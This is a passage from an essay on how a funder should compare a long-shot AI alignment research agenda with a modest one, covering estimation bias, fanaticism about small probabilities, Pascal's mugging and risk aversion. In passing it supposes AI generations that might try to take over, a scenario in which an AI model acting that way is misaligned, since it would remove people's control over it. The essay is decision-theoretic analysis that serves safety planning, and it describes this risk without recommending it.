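| 1 order | 2 orders | 0.25% | 1.9% | 0.74 points |
| Half an order | 1 order | 0.25% | 0.43% | 0.17 points |

In the last two rows the prior counts for four times as much as the estimate, so the medians are the same, but the long shot beats the modest agenda in only one of them. A wide prior favours the long shot before anybody has made an estimate. With a spread of one order of magnitude, the prior's mean is 1.2%. A low estimate can reverse this. If its error is also one order of magnitude, the long shot loses when the adviser puts p below about 0.7%. But to reject the long shot despite an estimate of 10%, the funder has to be fairly confident that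 few ambitious agendas have a p far above 0.1%.

That confidence is hard to justify, because nobody has a good list of comparable agendas. David Barry, commenting on Karnofsky's post, showed how much the width of a prior can matter. He took an estimate of $100 per life saved for one kind of charity and assumed it came from the top 5% of the range. The prior expectation is then $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of such charities span four orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness, and $260 if they span only one.

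Shrinkage can also go too far. *Bayesian Adjustment* warns that an estimate may already include a prior. Christiano surely knows that most ambitious research fails, and he probably allowed for it when he gave ARC a 10% chance. A funder who lowers his figure for the same reason would count that fact twice. The adjustment should cover only the difference between the funder's prior and Christiano's.

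A simpler test from the same essay assumes that the reasoning behind the estimate either is sound or fails completely. If p is 10% when the reasoning is sound and zero when it fails, the long shot beats the modest agenda whenever the funder gives the reasoning more than a 10% chance of being sound.

### Very small chances and long plans

Shrinkage corrects for random error but not for errors that all go in the same direction, and estimates of very small chances may have this problem. Most people have some feeling for a chance of 1 in 100, but hardly anyone can feel the difference between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. People can't learn the difference from experience either. An adviser who correctly gave 3,000 agendas a 1 in 1,000 chance each would still have a 5% chance of seeing none of them succeed, and no adviser will ever judge that many.

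An adviser who can't take seriously any chance smaller than 1 in 1,000 will give that figure to agendas whose true chance is 1 in 100,000, unless they round down to zero, as Matolcsi did. This overestimate is harmless in the worked example because both figures are well below break-even, but it matters for cheap long shots. Suppose a project costs a hundredth of the budget and would still remove 40 points if it worked. The same money would buy 0.004 points from the modest agenda, so the break-even probability is 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. The adviser's 1 in 1,000 would make the project look ten times as good as the modest agenda when, at a true chance of 1 in 100,000, it is only a tenth as good.

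People also overestimate the chance of success when a plan has many steps that must all succeed. If a plan has six steps and each has an 80% chance of working once the earlier ones have worked, the whole plan has a 26% chance. If the true figure for each step is 60%, the plan's chance is under 5%. An adviser who is only mildly optimistic about each step can therefore overestimate p more than fivefold. Any step that nobody thought of lowers the chance further.

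Multiplying can also make p too low. The steps of a research agenda often depend on the same underlying idea, so success at the first makes success at the others more likely. An adviser who estimates each step's chance at the start and multiplies them will miss this. An agenda may also succeed in more than one way. ARC might miss its most ambitious goals and still produce the intermediate framework that Hilton hoped for, although that would probably be worth less than 40 points.

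### Advocates and their impact stories

The people who know an agenda best are usually those working on it, but they chose to work on it, and the optimizer's curse applies to that choice too. Suppose an agenda's true p is 0.1%, researchers' estimates of it have an error of one order of magnitude, and everyone who puts it above 1% joins. About 16% of researchers will join, and half of them will think p is at least 2.6%, which is 26 times too high. Averaging their estimates doesn't help, because the sceptics are working elsewhere. People who leave are selected for low estimates. ARC's staff usually said 10–20%, while Matolcsi, who had left, said "~0%". We would expect roughly this pattern even if they were all reasoning carefully.

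Researchers' motives can push estimates higher still. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that researchers can easily rationalize why their work matters by concentrating on the possible futures in which it turns out to be important. Money, prestige and a sincere wish to have an impact all encourage them to do this. Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, compares these arguments to an investor's promise to stay in a stock market bubble and sell just before it bursts. Such timing is possible in principle, but it depends on what many other people do, and investors easily fool themselves about it.

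Ngo mainly criticizes what he calls pragmatic alignment, a network of people who accepted arguments about consequences as a reason to build AI systems or work with AI companies, and who almost never challenged anyone for misusing those arguments. He recalls a colleague at OpenAI presenting WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, as an alignment project, on the grounds that a model that can look things up will be more honest. WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. Ngo uses the word "pessimization" for a tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals.

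Ngo also has a concern about ARC. He says Christiano's earlier theoretical proposals for supervising AI led to engineering work that had little to do with the theory. Ngo is "somewhat worried" that the same could happen to Christiano's current research, though he has not studied it closely.

The argument gives a funder a reason to distrust impact stories but no way to tell how exaggerated they are. It also applies to the deep scientific work that Ngo prefers. The leader of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check, replied that Ngo overrates how well anyone can recognize real progress by argument alone. On this view, practical applications are a good way to find out which insights are real. That is a serious problem for a long shot, which may have no applications until it succeeds. Ngo suggests that people publicly state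 the beliefs their decisions depend on and admit when events disprove them. ARC could do this now, since Christiano thinks it may learn within a year that its technical bet has failed.

### Whether modest agendas look too good as well

People can overestimate modest agendas for the same reasons, but they are more likely to overestimate the payoff than p. A technique can work exactly as its inventors hoped without changing the risk of catastrophe.

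Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, shows how this can happen. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. The technique clearly worked, but Ngo thinks it also helped make chatbots popular and so sped up AI development. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect without it. Ngo expects something similar from current work on scalable oversight. He thinks most of it will be good enough to produce training data for today's models but not to supervise much more capable ones reliably.

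The Anthropic researcher accepted that progress in alignment almost inevitably makes AI more commercially valuable, but said Ngo had assumed that the benefits were close to zero. The researcher's examples of benefits were that today's models could be doing much more damage than they are, and that people can still read most of their reasoning. Ngo replied that many things had gone better than expected, but mostly through luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. If nobody can, the modest agenda's payoff of 0.5 points is as hard to defend as any estimate of p, and might even be negative.

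If an AI company would have developed a technique anyway to improve its products, a funder who pays for the technique removes no risk, however well it works.

The benefit may also depend on a long plan succeeding. The Anthropic researcher defends small improvements as part of a plan in which each generation of AI helps to make the next one safe. Each generation must meet two conditions. It must not take over, either because it doesn't try or because it fails, and it must be useful enough to ensure that its successor meets both conditions too. Over five generations that makes ten conditions. If each has a 95% chance of holding given that the earlier ones held, the plan has about a 60% chance of working, and at 90% each, the chance falls to about 35%.

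Finally, the funder probably chose the modest agenda from a list. If the list had 20 equally good modest agendas, and the estimates of their payoffs had errors of half an order of magnitude, the highest estimate would be about 8.6 times the true payoff. An estimated payoff of 0.5 points would really be 0.06, and the agenda's expected risk reduction would be 0.05 points instead of 0.4. The break-even probability for the long shot would fall from 1% to about 0.12%. The long shot's estimated payoff may also be too high, since 40 points is most of the 50 available and the estimate could be too high by more than it could be too low. But even if the true payoff were 20 points, a p of 0.43%, the lowest posterior mean in the table above, would make the long shot worth 0.09 points, nearly twice as much as the modest agenda.

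## Fanaticism about small probabilities

A funder may correct every estimate for these errors and still find that the long shot has the higher expected value. Some people would object to choosing by expected value at all. If a large enough payoff can always make up for a small chance, the funder should apparently give up any amount of good for a one-in-a-trillion chance of something enormous. Philosophers call this view fanaticism and still disagree about whether it is a mistake, but the case for the long shot in the worked example doesn't depend on accepting it.

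### Dyson's Wager

*In defence of fanaticism*, by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson, describes a hypothetical donor who has $2,000 to give to one of two charities. One distributes bednets and would certainly prevent one death from malaria. The other studies how to compute with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the very distant future. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably doesn't, minds running on positronium could live blissful lives for ever. The donation would have a tiny chance of bringing infinitely many such lives into existence. Wilkinson calls this choice Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who first suggested computing with positronium.

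Expected value favours the positronium research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. A donor who funds it would almost certainly be letting somebody die for nothing. The ranking would stay the same even if the bednets saved a billion people instead of one.

Fanaticism is the claim that for every probability ε above zero and every finite value v, there is some finite value V such that getting V with probability ε, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting v for certain. Expected value theory implies this if value has no upper limit, because any V greater than v/ε is enough. If v is one life saved and ε is one in a trillion, V must be more than a trillion lives. Fanaticism is weaker than expected value theory because it doesn't specify how large V must be. It also doesn't imply that anyone can actually obtain a payoff that large.

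The usual objection to fanaticism is that it is absurd. Wilkinson replies that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in 1 million chance. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk at all.

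Bradley Monton, another philosopher, objects that people live only once. Maximizing expected value works well over many repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a fanatical gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson accepts that this objection has some force when people choose for themselves. But how well the whole world goes depends on the decisions of countless people, and if all of them maximize expected value, some of the gambles will succeed.

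### Wilkinson's case for fanaticism

Wilkinson argues for fanaticism without assuming expected value theory. His simplest argument, which the philosopher Nicholas Beckstead devised, is a chain of trades. It starts with one life saved for certain. Saving 10 billion people with probability 0.999999 seems better. Saving a vastly larger number with probability 0.999999² seems better still, and so on. After about 14 million trades, the probability of saving anybody is below one in a million. If each option is better than the one before it, the last is better than the first.

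One premise, which Wilkinson calls Minimal Tradeoffs, is that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for cutting its probability by some fixed proportion. The proportion has to be fixed because otherwise successive cuts might shrink so quickly that the probability never fell below, say, 50%. An opponent can reply that there is a probability below which no prize is large enough, even if nobody can say exactly where it lies. Wilkinson admits that this view is only a little counterintuitive, and perhaps less so than fanaticism.

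The other premise is transitivity, the principle that an option which beats a second one must also beat anything the second one beats. Some philosophers, notably Larry Temkin, reject it. Gustafsson (2022) describes the standard reply in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with A, you would trade it for C, then trade C for B, and then pay a small sum to trade B for A. You would have A again but less money, and the same trades could be repeated.

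Wilkinson's next argument assumes Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying the value of every possible outcome by the same number never changes which option is better. Suppose somebody who rejects fanaticism thinks that saving ten people for certain is at least as good as a one-in-a-million chance of saving any number. By Scale Independence, they must also think this about saving one person for certain. If a one-in-a-million chance of saving some huge number were better than saving one person, then a one-in-a-million chance of saving ten times that number would be better than saving ten people, which they have denied.

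Keeping Scale Independence requires saying that any certain benefit, however small, is no worse than a one-in-a-million chance of any prize, however large. But then there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as you like, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than even a trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson thinks this is absurd.

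An opponent can instead reject Scale Independence. Wilkinson says this would make sense for dollars or apples, which become less useful the more one has, but not for moral value, since the thousandth life saved is worth as much as the first. However, someone can value every life equally and still become more cautious as the stakes rise. Scale Independence rules out that attitude to risk but provides no argument against it.

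His last argument concerns events the choice can't affect. It starts from Background Independence, the premise that adding the same fixed outcome to both options doesn't change their ranking. If this were false, which charity is better might depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt.

Suppose the donor is very unsure how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley, with substantial chances of extremely good and extremely bad values. The total value of the world is then so uncertain that a small guaranteed gain barely changes the chance of reaching any particular level, while a tiny chance of an enormous gain can change it more. With the right kind of uncertainty, the risky option stochastically dominates the safe one, meaning it is at least as likely to reach every level and more likely to reach some. Even people who reject fanaticism should then choose the risky option. Yet they know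 that if archaeologists settled the question, they would no longer consider it better, whatever the archaeologists had found. Wilkinson calls this the Indology Objection and thinks such a change of mind is more absurd than fanaticism.

*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) shows that fanatics have the same problem. Fanaticism allows gambles that are better than every one of their possible results. The classic example is the St Petersburg gamble, which might offer a 1/2 chance of saving 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of saving 4, a 1/8 chance of saving 8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, but it always saves a finite number of lives. A donor choosing between two separate gambles of this kind should clearly prefer the one with slightly better prizes. But once the donor learns its result, that finite number of lives is worth less than the other gamble, which is still unresolved.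 The fanatic therefore also knows in advance that learning more would overturn the choice.

Russell proves that stochastic dominance and the principle behind the Indology Objection together imply that fanaticism is false. The objection's premises can't all be true, so it can't establish fanaticism. Narrower versions of the principle would still support fanaticism, but they are hard to motivate without also motivating the general one. Russell does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true. His result weakens the Indology Objection, which Wilkinson considers the most compelling of these arguments, more than it weakens the chain of trades, which Wilkinson considers the least compelling.

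### Recklessness, timidity and intransitivity

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) turn the chain of trades into a paradox without taking a side. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the number of years by 10 and the probability of getting them by 0.999. The person accepts 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working.

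Anyone who evaluates such offers must be reckless, be timid, or reject transitivity. Reckless people would give up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one, which is almost exactly what Wilkinson calls fanaticism. Timid people will at some point refuse a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize becomes. People who reject transitivity risk becoming money pumps.

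Timidity is harder to defend than it looks. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. A new version is just as likely to pay out, but saves 10,000 people in 99% of those cases and 999 in the other 1%. That seems a clear improvement, and so does each further change that multiplies the likelier prize by ten and lowers the other by one person. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person may have to say that this is no better than the original raffle, and must therefore reject at least one of the changes.

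Beckstead and Thomas also argue that timidity makes choices depend on distant galaxies. Suppose one project would create a trillion times as many happy lives as another and is a trillion times as likely to succeed. The larger project is surely better. But suppose also that another galaxy might contain as many happy people as the smaller project would create, in exactly the cases where the larger project would succeed. Then the smaller project slightly raises the probability that at least that many happy people exist, while the larger one doesn't change that probability but greatly increases the number who might exist. In some such cases, a timid person can't prefer the larger project, even though neither project affects the other galaxy.

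Russell objects that the general principle behind this argument, that unaffected places never matter, leads to a contradiction if only the number of happy lives counts. Let W be the St Petersburg gamble, and let X and Y each have the same probabilities as W but one life fewer in every outcome. W is better than both X and Y, so the principle implies that W here and W in a distant galaxy are better than X here and Y there. But suppose an extra coin toss determines which of X and Y yields one life and which yields twice the result of W, minus one. X and Y then have the right probabilities, and their total is always twice the result of W, the same as the total from two copies of W. So X and Y together can't be worse than two copies of W. Beckstead and Thomas could restrict their principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but Russell doubts that there is a good reason to trust it only for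 those gambles.

One problem with recklessness is that reckless people may consider a gamble better than every result it could have. Another is what Beckstead and Thomas call infinity obsession. For any certain finite good, the reckless prefer a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize. The same chance of an infinite prize is at least as good, so they must prefer any chance of an infinite prize, however small, to any finite good. A reckless person would therefore choose the positronium research over saving any finite number of lives, unless the research were proved to have no chance of success.

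### Ignoring small chances and limiting utility

One way to avoid recklessness is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. *Summary*, a forum digest of Petra Kosonen's paper *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, mentions two old proposals. The Comte de Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, a risk most people ignore. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested 1 in 144,768 on similar grounds.

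The philosopher Nick Smith offers a modern argument for a threshold. He argues that people can't calculate probabilities with unlimited precision, so rules for choosing must allow a margin of error. If people may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, they should also be allowed to ignore outcomes with a probability very close to zero. Wilkinson replies that the rule "ignore anything below ε" would then need its own margin of error, which would allow people to ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything.

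Thresholds also give strange results when there are many outcomes. Pruss (2022) describes a lottery that draws a whole number between −1 and a very large number and pays that many dollars. The lottery is obviously worth playing, but every outcome has a tiny probability, so a person who ignores small probabilities has nothing left to consider. Whether a risk falls below the threshold can also depend on how the event is described. The chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity on a particular day in 2055 may fall below the threshold while the chance of extinction this century exceeds it.

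Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, tail discounting, which ignores the best and worst ends of the distribution except to break ties. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, for example, it ignores the best and worst ten-thousandths. It deals with Pruss's lottery because nearly all the results remain. But creating 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one life with a probability just above it, even if the probabilities differ by only a trillionth of a percentage point. Tail discounting is also still reckless above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough payoff can still outweigh any certain good, and it is hard to believe that the difference between these probabilities matters so much.

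The other common way to avoid fanaticism is to use a utility function with an upper bound, so that each further improvement counts for less. The devil's trades then eventually stop being attractive. But such a function also leads to extreme caution in ordinary gambles. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life is very close to the bound. One coin toss offers 10 billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A person with this utility function may prefer the first toss to avoid the extra second of misery.

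Even a bounded utility function can favor betting on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose past, as far as anyone can tell, was just as good as its present. If the historians are right about that past, the world is already near the upper bound of utility and nothing can improve it much. The citizens might therefore do better to choose a policy that helps a few people in the unlikely event that the historians are wrong than one that helps everybody if they are right.

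Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues that most philosophers have studied the wrong kind of case. People rarely choose between a certain good and a tiny chance of a larger one. A voter's candidate, for example, usually has a middling chance of winning, which one more vote raises very slightly. Anyone who wants to avoid fanaticism in practice would also have to refuse to trade a guaranteed improvement of some kind for a small enough shift in probability like this one.

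Tarsney proves that such a rule leads to circular preferences. For example, a person might always prefer a guaranteed one-level improvement to shifting a 1 in 1,000 probability from a worse outcome to a better one, however much better it is. This person holds a lottery with 1,000 equally likely tickets, each with a prize at level 1,001. You offer to raise every prize by one level and then lower the first ticket's prize by 1,001 levels. The person accepts, because the drop affects only one ticket in 1,000. After you make the same trade for each of the other tickets, every prize is at level 1,000. The person preferred each new lottery to the one before, but is now certain to be worse off than at the start.

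Tarsney thinks the only premise anyone could plausibly reject is that preferences shouldn't form a cycle. If somebody ignored only differences below 1 in 10¹⁵, the cycle would have at least 10¹⁵ steps, and nobody could exploit it in practice. Tarsney still finds such a cycle unacceptable and prefers a middle position, on which a rational person may have no preference between the certain good and the gamble.

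### Whether the long shot is a fanatical choice

A funder doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because the long shot differs from these cases in two ways. First, its probabilities are much larger. The break-even probability in the worked example is 1 in 100 and the lowest estimate is 1 in 10,000, while the devil's last ticket has a chance below 1 in 10²¹.

The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* suggests one in a million as a cautious limit, above which nobody should worry about fanaticism. Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, so the chance of a failure on a typical flight is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Pilots still plan for one before every take-off, and most people would think less of a pilot who didn't. A research agenda with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success may be a bad investment, but it isn't absurd in the way Dyson's Wager is.

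Some readers of the post thought that the real problem is poor evidence. They would take a one-in-a-trillion chance at face value if it came from a good model of asteroid orbits, but not a larger chance that somebody had more or less made up. The long shot's p has no such model behind it, so this worry applies. The author replied that a sceptical prior, or a discount for weak evidence, deals with the worry better than a rule about which probabilities to ignore. That seems right, because once the funder has lowered the estimate to allow for weak evidence, rejecting the long shot as fanatical would count the same weakness twice.

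Another reader proposed testing the reasoning by asking whether it supports the opposite action equally well. If the long shot had a 1 in 10,000 chance of removing 40 points and an equal chance of adding 40, perhaps by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner, its expected value would be zero. A harm that unlikely would hardly matter for an agenda with a p near 10%. The lower p is, the more the funder needs a specific reason to think the agenda is more likely to help than to harm.

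The second difference is that the payoff has a limit. A fanatic can always imagine a larger prize to make up for a smaller probability, but no research agenda can remove more risk than there is, which in the example is 50 points.

| Success probability | Payoff needed to match the modest agenda's 0.4 points | Possible if the total risk is 50 points? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 points | Yes |
| 1 in 100 | 40 points | Yes |
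| 0.8% | 50 points | Only by removing all the risk |
| 1 in 1,000 | 400 points | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,000 points | No |

So no agenda with a p below 0.8% can beat the modest agenda, and maximizing expected value already rules out the very long shots. If the total risk were 20%, as in Christiano's example, the minimum p would be 2%. Both minimums assume that the agendas cost the same. For a project that cost a hundredth as much, the 0.8% minimum would fall to 1 in 12,500.

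The enormous value of the future doesn't remove this limit, because it multiplies both agendas' expected risk reduction by the same number and so can't change their ranking. Tarsney quotes an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that an interstellar civilization could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives. If avoiding a catastrophe is worth 10⁵² lives, then removing each percentage point of risk is worth 10⁵⁰ lives, whichever agenda removes it.

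Fanaticism matters when one of the options isn't meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe. In Kosonen's estimates, $10,000 given to the Against Malaria Foundation saves 2.5 lives, while the same sum spent on AI safety lowers the risk of human extinction by 1 in 10 billion. AI safety then saves more lives in expectation if more than 25 billion people would live in the future, barring extinction. A donor choosing between the two is weighing a nearly certain benefit against a tiny chance of a huge one, and has to take the arguments about fanaticism more seriously. A funder who has already decided to spend the money on alignment does not face that choice.

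Even someone who rejects fanaticism may rank the two agendas by expected value. If p is 2%, the long shot would lower the overall chance of catastrophe from 50% to 49.2%, while the modest agenda would lower it to 49.6%. If all that matters is whether the catastrophe happens, a bounded utility function gives the same ranking as an unbounded one, because there are only two possible outcomes. Tail discounting also gives the same ranking, because both outcomes have a probability near one half and neither lies wholly in the tails. A funder who cares about the difference the money makes, and not only about how the world turns out, could still choose the modest agenda.

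### When the payoff has no limit

The limit on the payoff doesn't hold if success would also make the future better, because points of risk don't measure that benefit. For example, an agenda that explained exactly what an AI system was computing might prevent a catastrophe and also let people trust AI with work that they would otherwise never hand over. They might then build a much better civilization.

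Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0 and an ordinary future without one is worth 1. The modest agenda then has an expected value of 0.004. If the long shot succeeds, it raises the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 50% to 90% and multiplies the value of the resulting future by k. Its expected value is p × (0.9k − 0.5). With k = 1, this is the original example, and the break-even probability is 1%. With k = 10, the break-even probability falls to 0.047%, and with k = 1,000,000 it falls to about 1 in 225 million. If k has no upper limit, the problem of fanaticism returns, because the long shot can have the higher expected value at any p above zero.

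The same thing can happen if catastrophes differ in how bad they are. An agenda that prevented a future full of suffering might be worth far more per point than one that prevented a brief collapse. A funder who relies on this argument should say how large the extra benefit is and why the modest agenda wouldn't share it. The modest agenda likely would share some of it, since people who avoid a catastrophe by modest means can improve the future later.

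### Pascal's mugging and one person's contribution

Critics often compare work on AI risk to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment that Eliezer Yudkowsky named after Blaise Pascal's wager on the existence of God. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to do an astronomical amount of good in return. You don't believe the stranger, but if the promised good is large enough, even a tiny probability that the promise is true seems to make handing over the wallet the better choice.

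Whether AI risk is a mugging depends on the chance that paying would make a difference, so the common reply that catastrophe is likely doesn't settle it. If astronomers announced a 50% chance that an asteroid would hit the Earth, a stranger who offered to deflect it by magic for $100 would be no more believable than before. In the worked example, the 50% risk is therefore no reason to reject the charge of fanaticism, but we could reject it if p were 1%.

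That 1% is the chance that the whole agenda succeeds, and one person's chance of deciding the outcome is much smaller. Suppose 1,000 donors share the cost equally and returns are proportional to funding. Each donor to the long shot adds 1 in 100,000 to its chance of success, which is worth 0.0004 points. Each donor to the modest agenda adds 1 in 1,250 to its chance of success, also worth 0.0004 points. Any large all-or-nothing project looks like a long shot to someone who pays for a thousandth of it, but dividing the cost reduces both chances in the same proportion and so doesn't change the comparison.

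Ignoring probabilities below a threshold changes the comparison. Under Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000, each donor should ignore the long shot but not the modest agenda. A single funder who paid for the whole long shot would have a 1% chance of success, and so should take it seriously. Under Condorcet's lower threshold, individual donors should take the long shot seriously too. If there were 10,000 donors instead of 1,000, each should ignore both agendas under Buffon's threshold.

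Kosonen makes a similar point about defences against an asteroid. Suppose there are 100,000 cheap interceptors, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. Together they have a 99.3% chance, but a person who ignores anything below 1 in 10,000 and considers the interceptors one at a time would launch none of them. Kosonen concludes that people should consider the chance that everybody's efforts together will succeed. A commenter on *Summary* objected that it is unclear why an individual should care about this collective chance, since nobody controls what everybody else does. But a donor who doesn't use a threshold doesn't need to consider it, because multiplying 1 in 100,000 by 40 points already gives that donor's share of the expected risk reduction.

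The comparison with Pascal's mugging would be fair if even an agenda's supporters gave it a one-in-a-trillion chance of success and answered every doubt by pointing to the size of the future. With 50 points of risk to remove, such an agenda would reduce risk by at most 0.00000000005 points in expectation, so a funder who maximized expected risk reduction would turn it down.

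## Risk aversion and the wish to make a difference

Even a funder who doesn't think it fanatical to back the long shot may dislike its odds. At the mean p of 1.45%, there is a 98.55% chance that the money achieves nothing, and people who turn down such odds usually say they are risk-averse. They could be cautious about how well the world turns out, or about how much difference their own money makes. In the worked example, the first kind of caution gives no reason to prefer the modest agenda, but the second can give a strong one.

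People are risk-averse about a quantity if they prefer a guaranteed amount of it to a gamble with the same average, such as $100 for sure over an even chance of $50 or $150. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) uses an example to show that a person can make more difference when the outcome is worse for the world. Jon hears of a landslide in a neighbouring town and can join the rescue. If the landslide is severe, his help will save 6 people and 14 will still die. If it is mild, his help will save 2 and only 1 will die. If Jon wants to make as large a difference as possible, he should hope for the severe landslide. By the same logic, an alignment researcher with that aim should hope that the risk from AI is high.

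### Caution about how the world turns out

Suppose the funder cares only about whether an AI catastrophe happens. The long shot leaves a risk of 10% if it works and 50% if it fails, so the total probability of catastrophe is 0.0145 × 10% + 0.9855 × 50%, or 49.42%. With the modest agenda, it is 49.60%.

The long shot stochastically dominates the modest agenda. There are only two possible outcomes, catastrophe or no catastrophe, and the long shot makes the better one more likely (50.58% against 50.40%). Every rule that respects stochastic dominance therefore ranks the long shot first.

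Economists generally model cautious people as maximizing expected utility with a concave utility function, one that rises more slowly as outcomes improve. If a catastrophe has utility u₀, its absence has utility u₁, and P is the chance of avoiding it, expected utility is u₀ + P(u₁ − u₀). Making the function more concave can change the gap between u₀ and u₁, but that gap is the same for both agendas, so the one with the higher P always has the higher expected utility.

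Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility represents caution in another way. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function R of the chance of getting at least that much. R rises continuously from 0 to 1 as the chance does. R(x) = x gives ordinary expected utility, while R(x) = x² discounts improvements further the less likely they are. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) gives the example of someone who prefers 30 units of a good for certain to an even chance of 100 or nothing, even though each unit is worth as much to them as the last. Squaring the probability explains this preference, since the gamble is then worth 0.5² × 100 = 25 units, less than the certain 30.

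If a catastrophe is worth 0 and its absence 1, squaring the probability of avoiding catastrophe gives the long shot 0.5058² = 0.2558 and the modest agenda 0.5040² = 0.2540. Any other R ranks them the same way, because R always rises with the probability. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains why both theories respect stochastic dominance in general. If one gamble dominates another, you can turn the worse one into the better one by splitting its outcomes into smaller pieces and improving some without worsening any. Both theories give every piece a positive weight, so each improvement raises the total. Easwaran extends Buchak's theory to allow infinite weight on the worst outcome, and even this version respects dominance.

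Uncertainty about p itself doesn't change this, because only the mean of its distribution affects the total probability of catastrophe.

### When there are more than two outcomes

The dominance argument assumes that all worlds without a catastrophe are equally good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) challenges Bostrom's similar assumption that likely futures are either very good or very bad. In its main example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would make civilization 5% less valuable at all future times by reducing diversity and entrenching authoritarian control. In expectation, the future has 95% of its full value with the government and 99% without it, so the option with the lower risk of extinction is worse.

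The two agendas are only 0.18 points apart, so a much smaller effect could reverse their order. If futures without a catastrophe were 0.35% less valuable when the funder backed the long shot than when it backed the modest agenda, the two agendas would have equal expected value. Neither would dominate, because the long shot would be more likely to avoid a catastrophe but the modest agenda would be more likely to lead to the best future. The effect could also go the other way and increase the long shot's lead.

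Pettigrew's model includes a future worse than extinction. Humanity may have a long happy future, a mediocre one, an early extinction or a long future of misery. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, and as good as the miserable one is bad. Preventing extinction makes both more likely by the same proportion, so it greatly increases expected utility. But a sufficiently risk-averse person gives so much weight to the miserable future that hastening extinction is the best option by their standards. Pettigrew leaves open whether to accept this conclusion or to treat it as a sign that one of the assumptions is wrong.

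A version of the worked example gives a similar result. Suppose a catastrophe is worth 0, a good future is worth 1, and one in ten of the futures without a catastrophe is miserable and worth −5. The long shot still has the higher expected value. But if the funder squares the probabilities as above, doing nothing ranks first, the modest agenda second and the long shot last. The modest agenda beats the long shot only because it prevents fewer catastrophes, so this kind of caution is a reason to fund neither.

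*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, a reply to Pettigrew, points out that even very risk-averse people need not want to hasten extinction, since working directly on the risks that humanity will face later might be better. For the funder, that would mean looking for a third agenda, one that makes miserable futures less likely.

One option can dominate another even when there are many possible outcomes. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) shows that enough uncertainty about the rest of the world, as in Wilkinson's Indus Valley example, can make the option with the higher expected value dominant. This is easiest to believe when the stakes are small compared with everything else that might be good or bad, and harder to believe in alignment research, where the stakes may include the whole human future.

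### Unknown probabilities and harmful failures

The 49.42% figure also depends on using a single distribution for p. If the funder keeps the whole range instead, the long shot dominates only where p is above the break-even 1%, and the modest agenda dominates below it. Greaves and colleagues note that, on one common model of choice under unknown probabilities, people always prefer an option that dominates under every probability they consider possible. Neither agenda dominates across the whole range, so the funder would need another rule, perhaps one that reflects aversion to unknown probabilities.

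The example also assumes that failed research does no harm. If a failed long shot instead raises the risk of catastrophe by h points, for instance by speeding up AI development, its expected risk reduction at the mean p is 0.58 − 0.99h points. This falls to the modest agenda's 0.4 when h is about 0.18. With only two outcomes, the funder can include this harm in the total probability of catastrophe and choose the agenda with the lower total, so the level of risk aversion still makes no difference. Other harms, such as wasted careers, would add further outcomes, and strict dominance would no longer hold, although these harms are very small compared with a catastrophe.

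### Caution about one's own difference

People with difference-making risk aversion are risk averse about how much better the world is than if they had done nothing. If lowering the risk of catastrophe counts as a difference in itself, the modest agenda has an 80% chance of making a difference and the long shot has about a 1.45% chance.

Laura Duffy's *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, suggests a way to measure how cautious a funder must be to switch. If the choice is between saving 10 people for certain and a chance of saving 1,000, someone who maximizes expected value takes the gamble when the chance is above 1%, while a cautious person requires a higher chance. The table applies Buchak's theory to the points of risk that the funder removes and assumes that R is a power of the probability.

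| Chance of saving 1,000 people needed to give up saving 10 for certain | R(x) | Long shot's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
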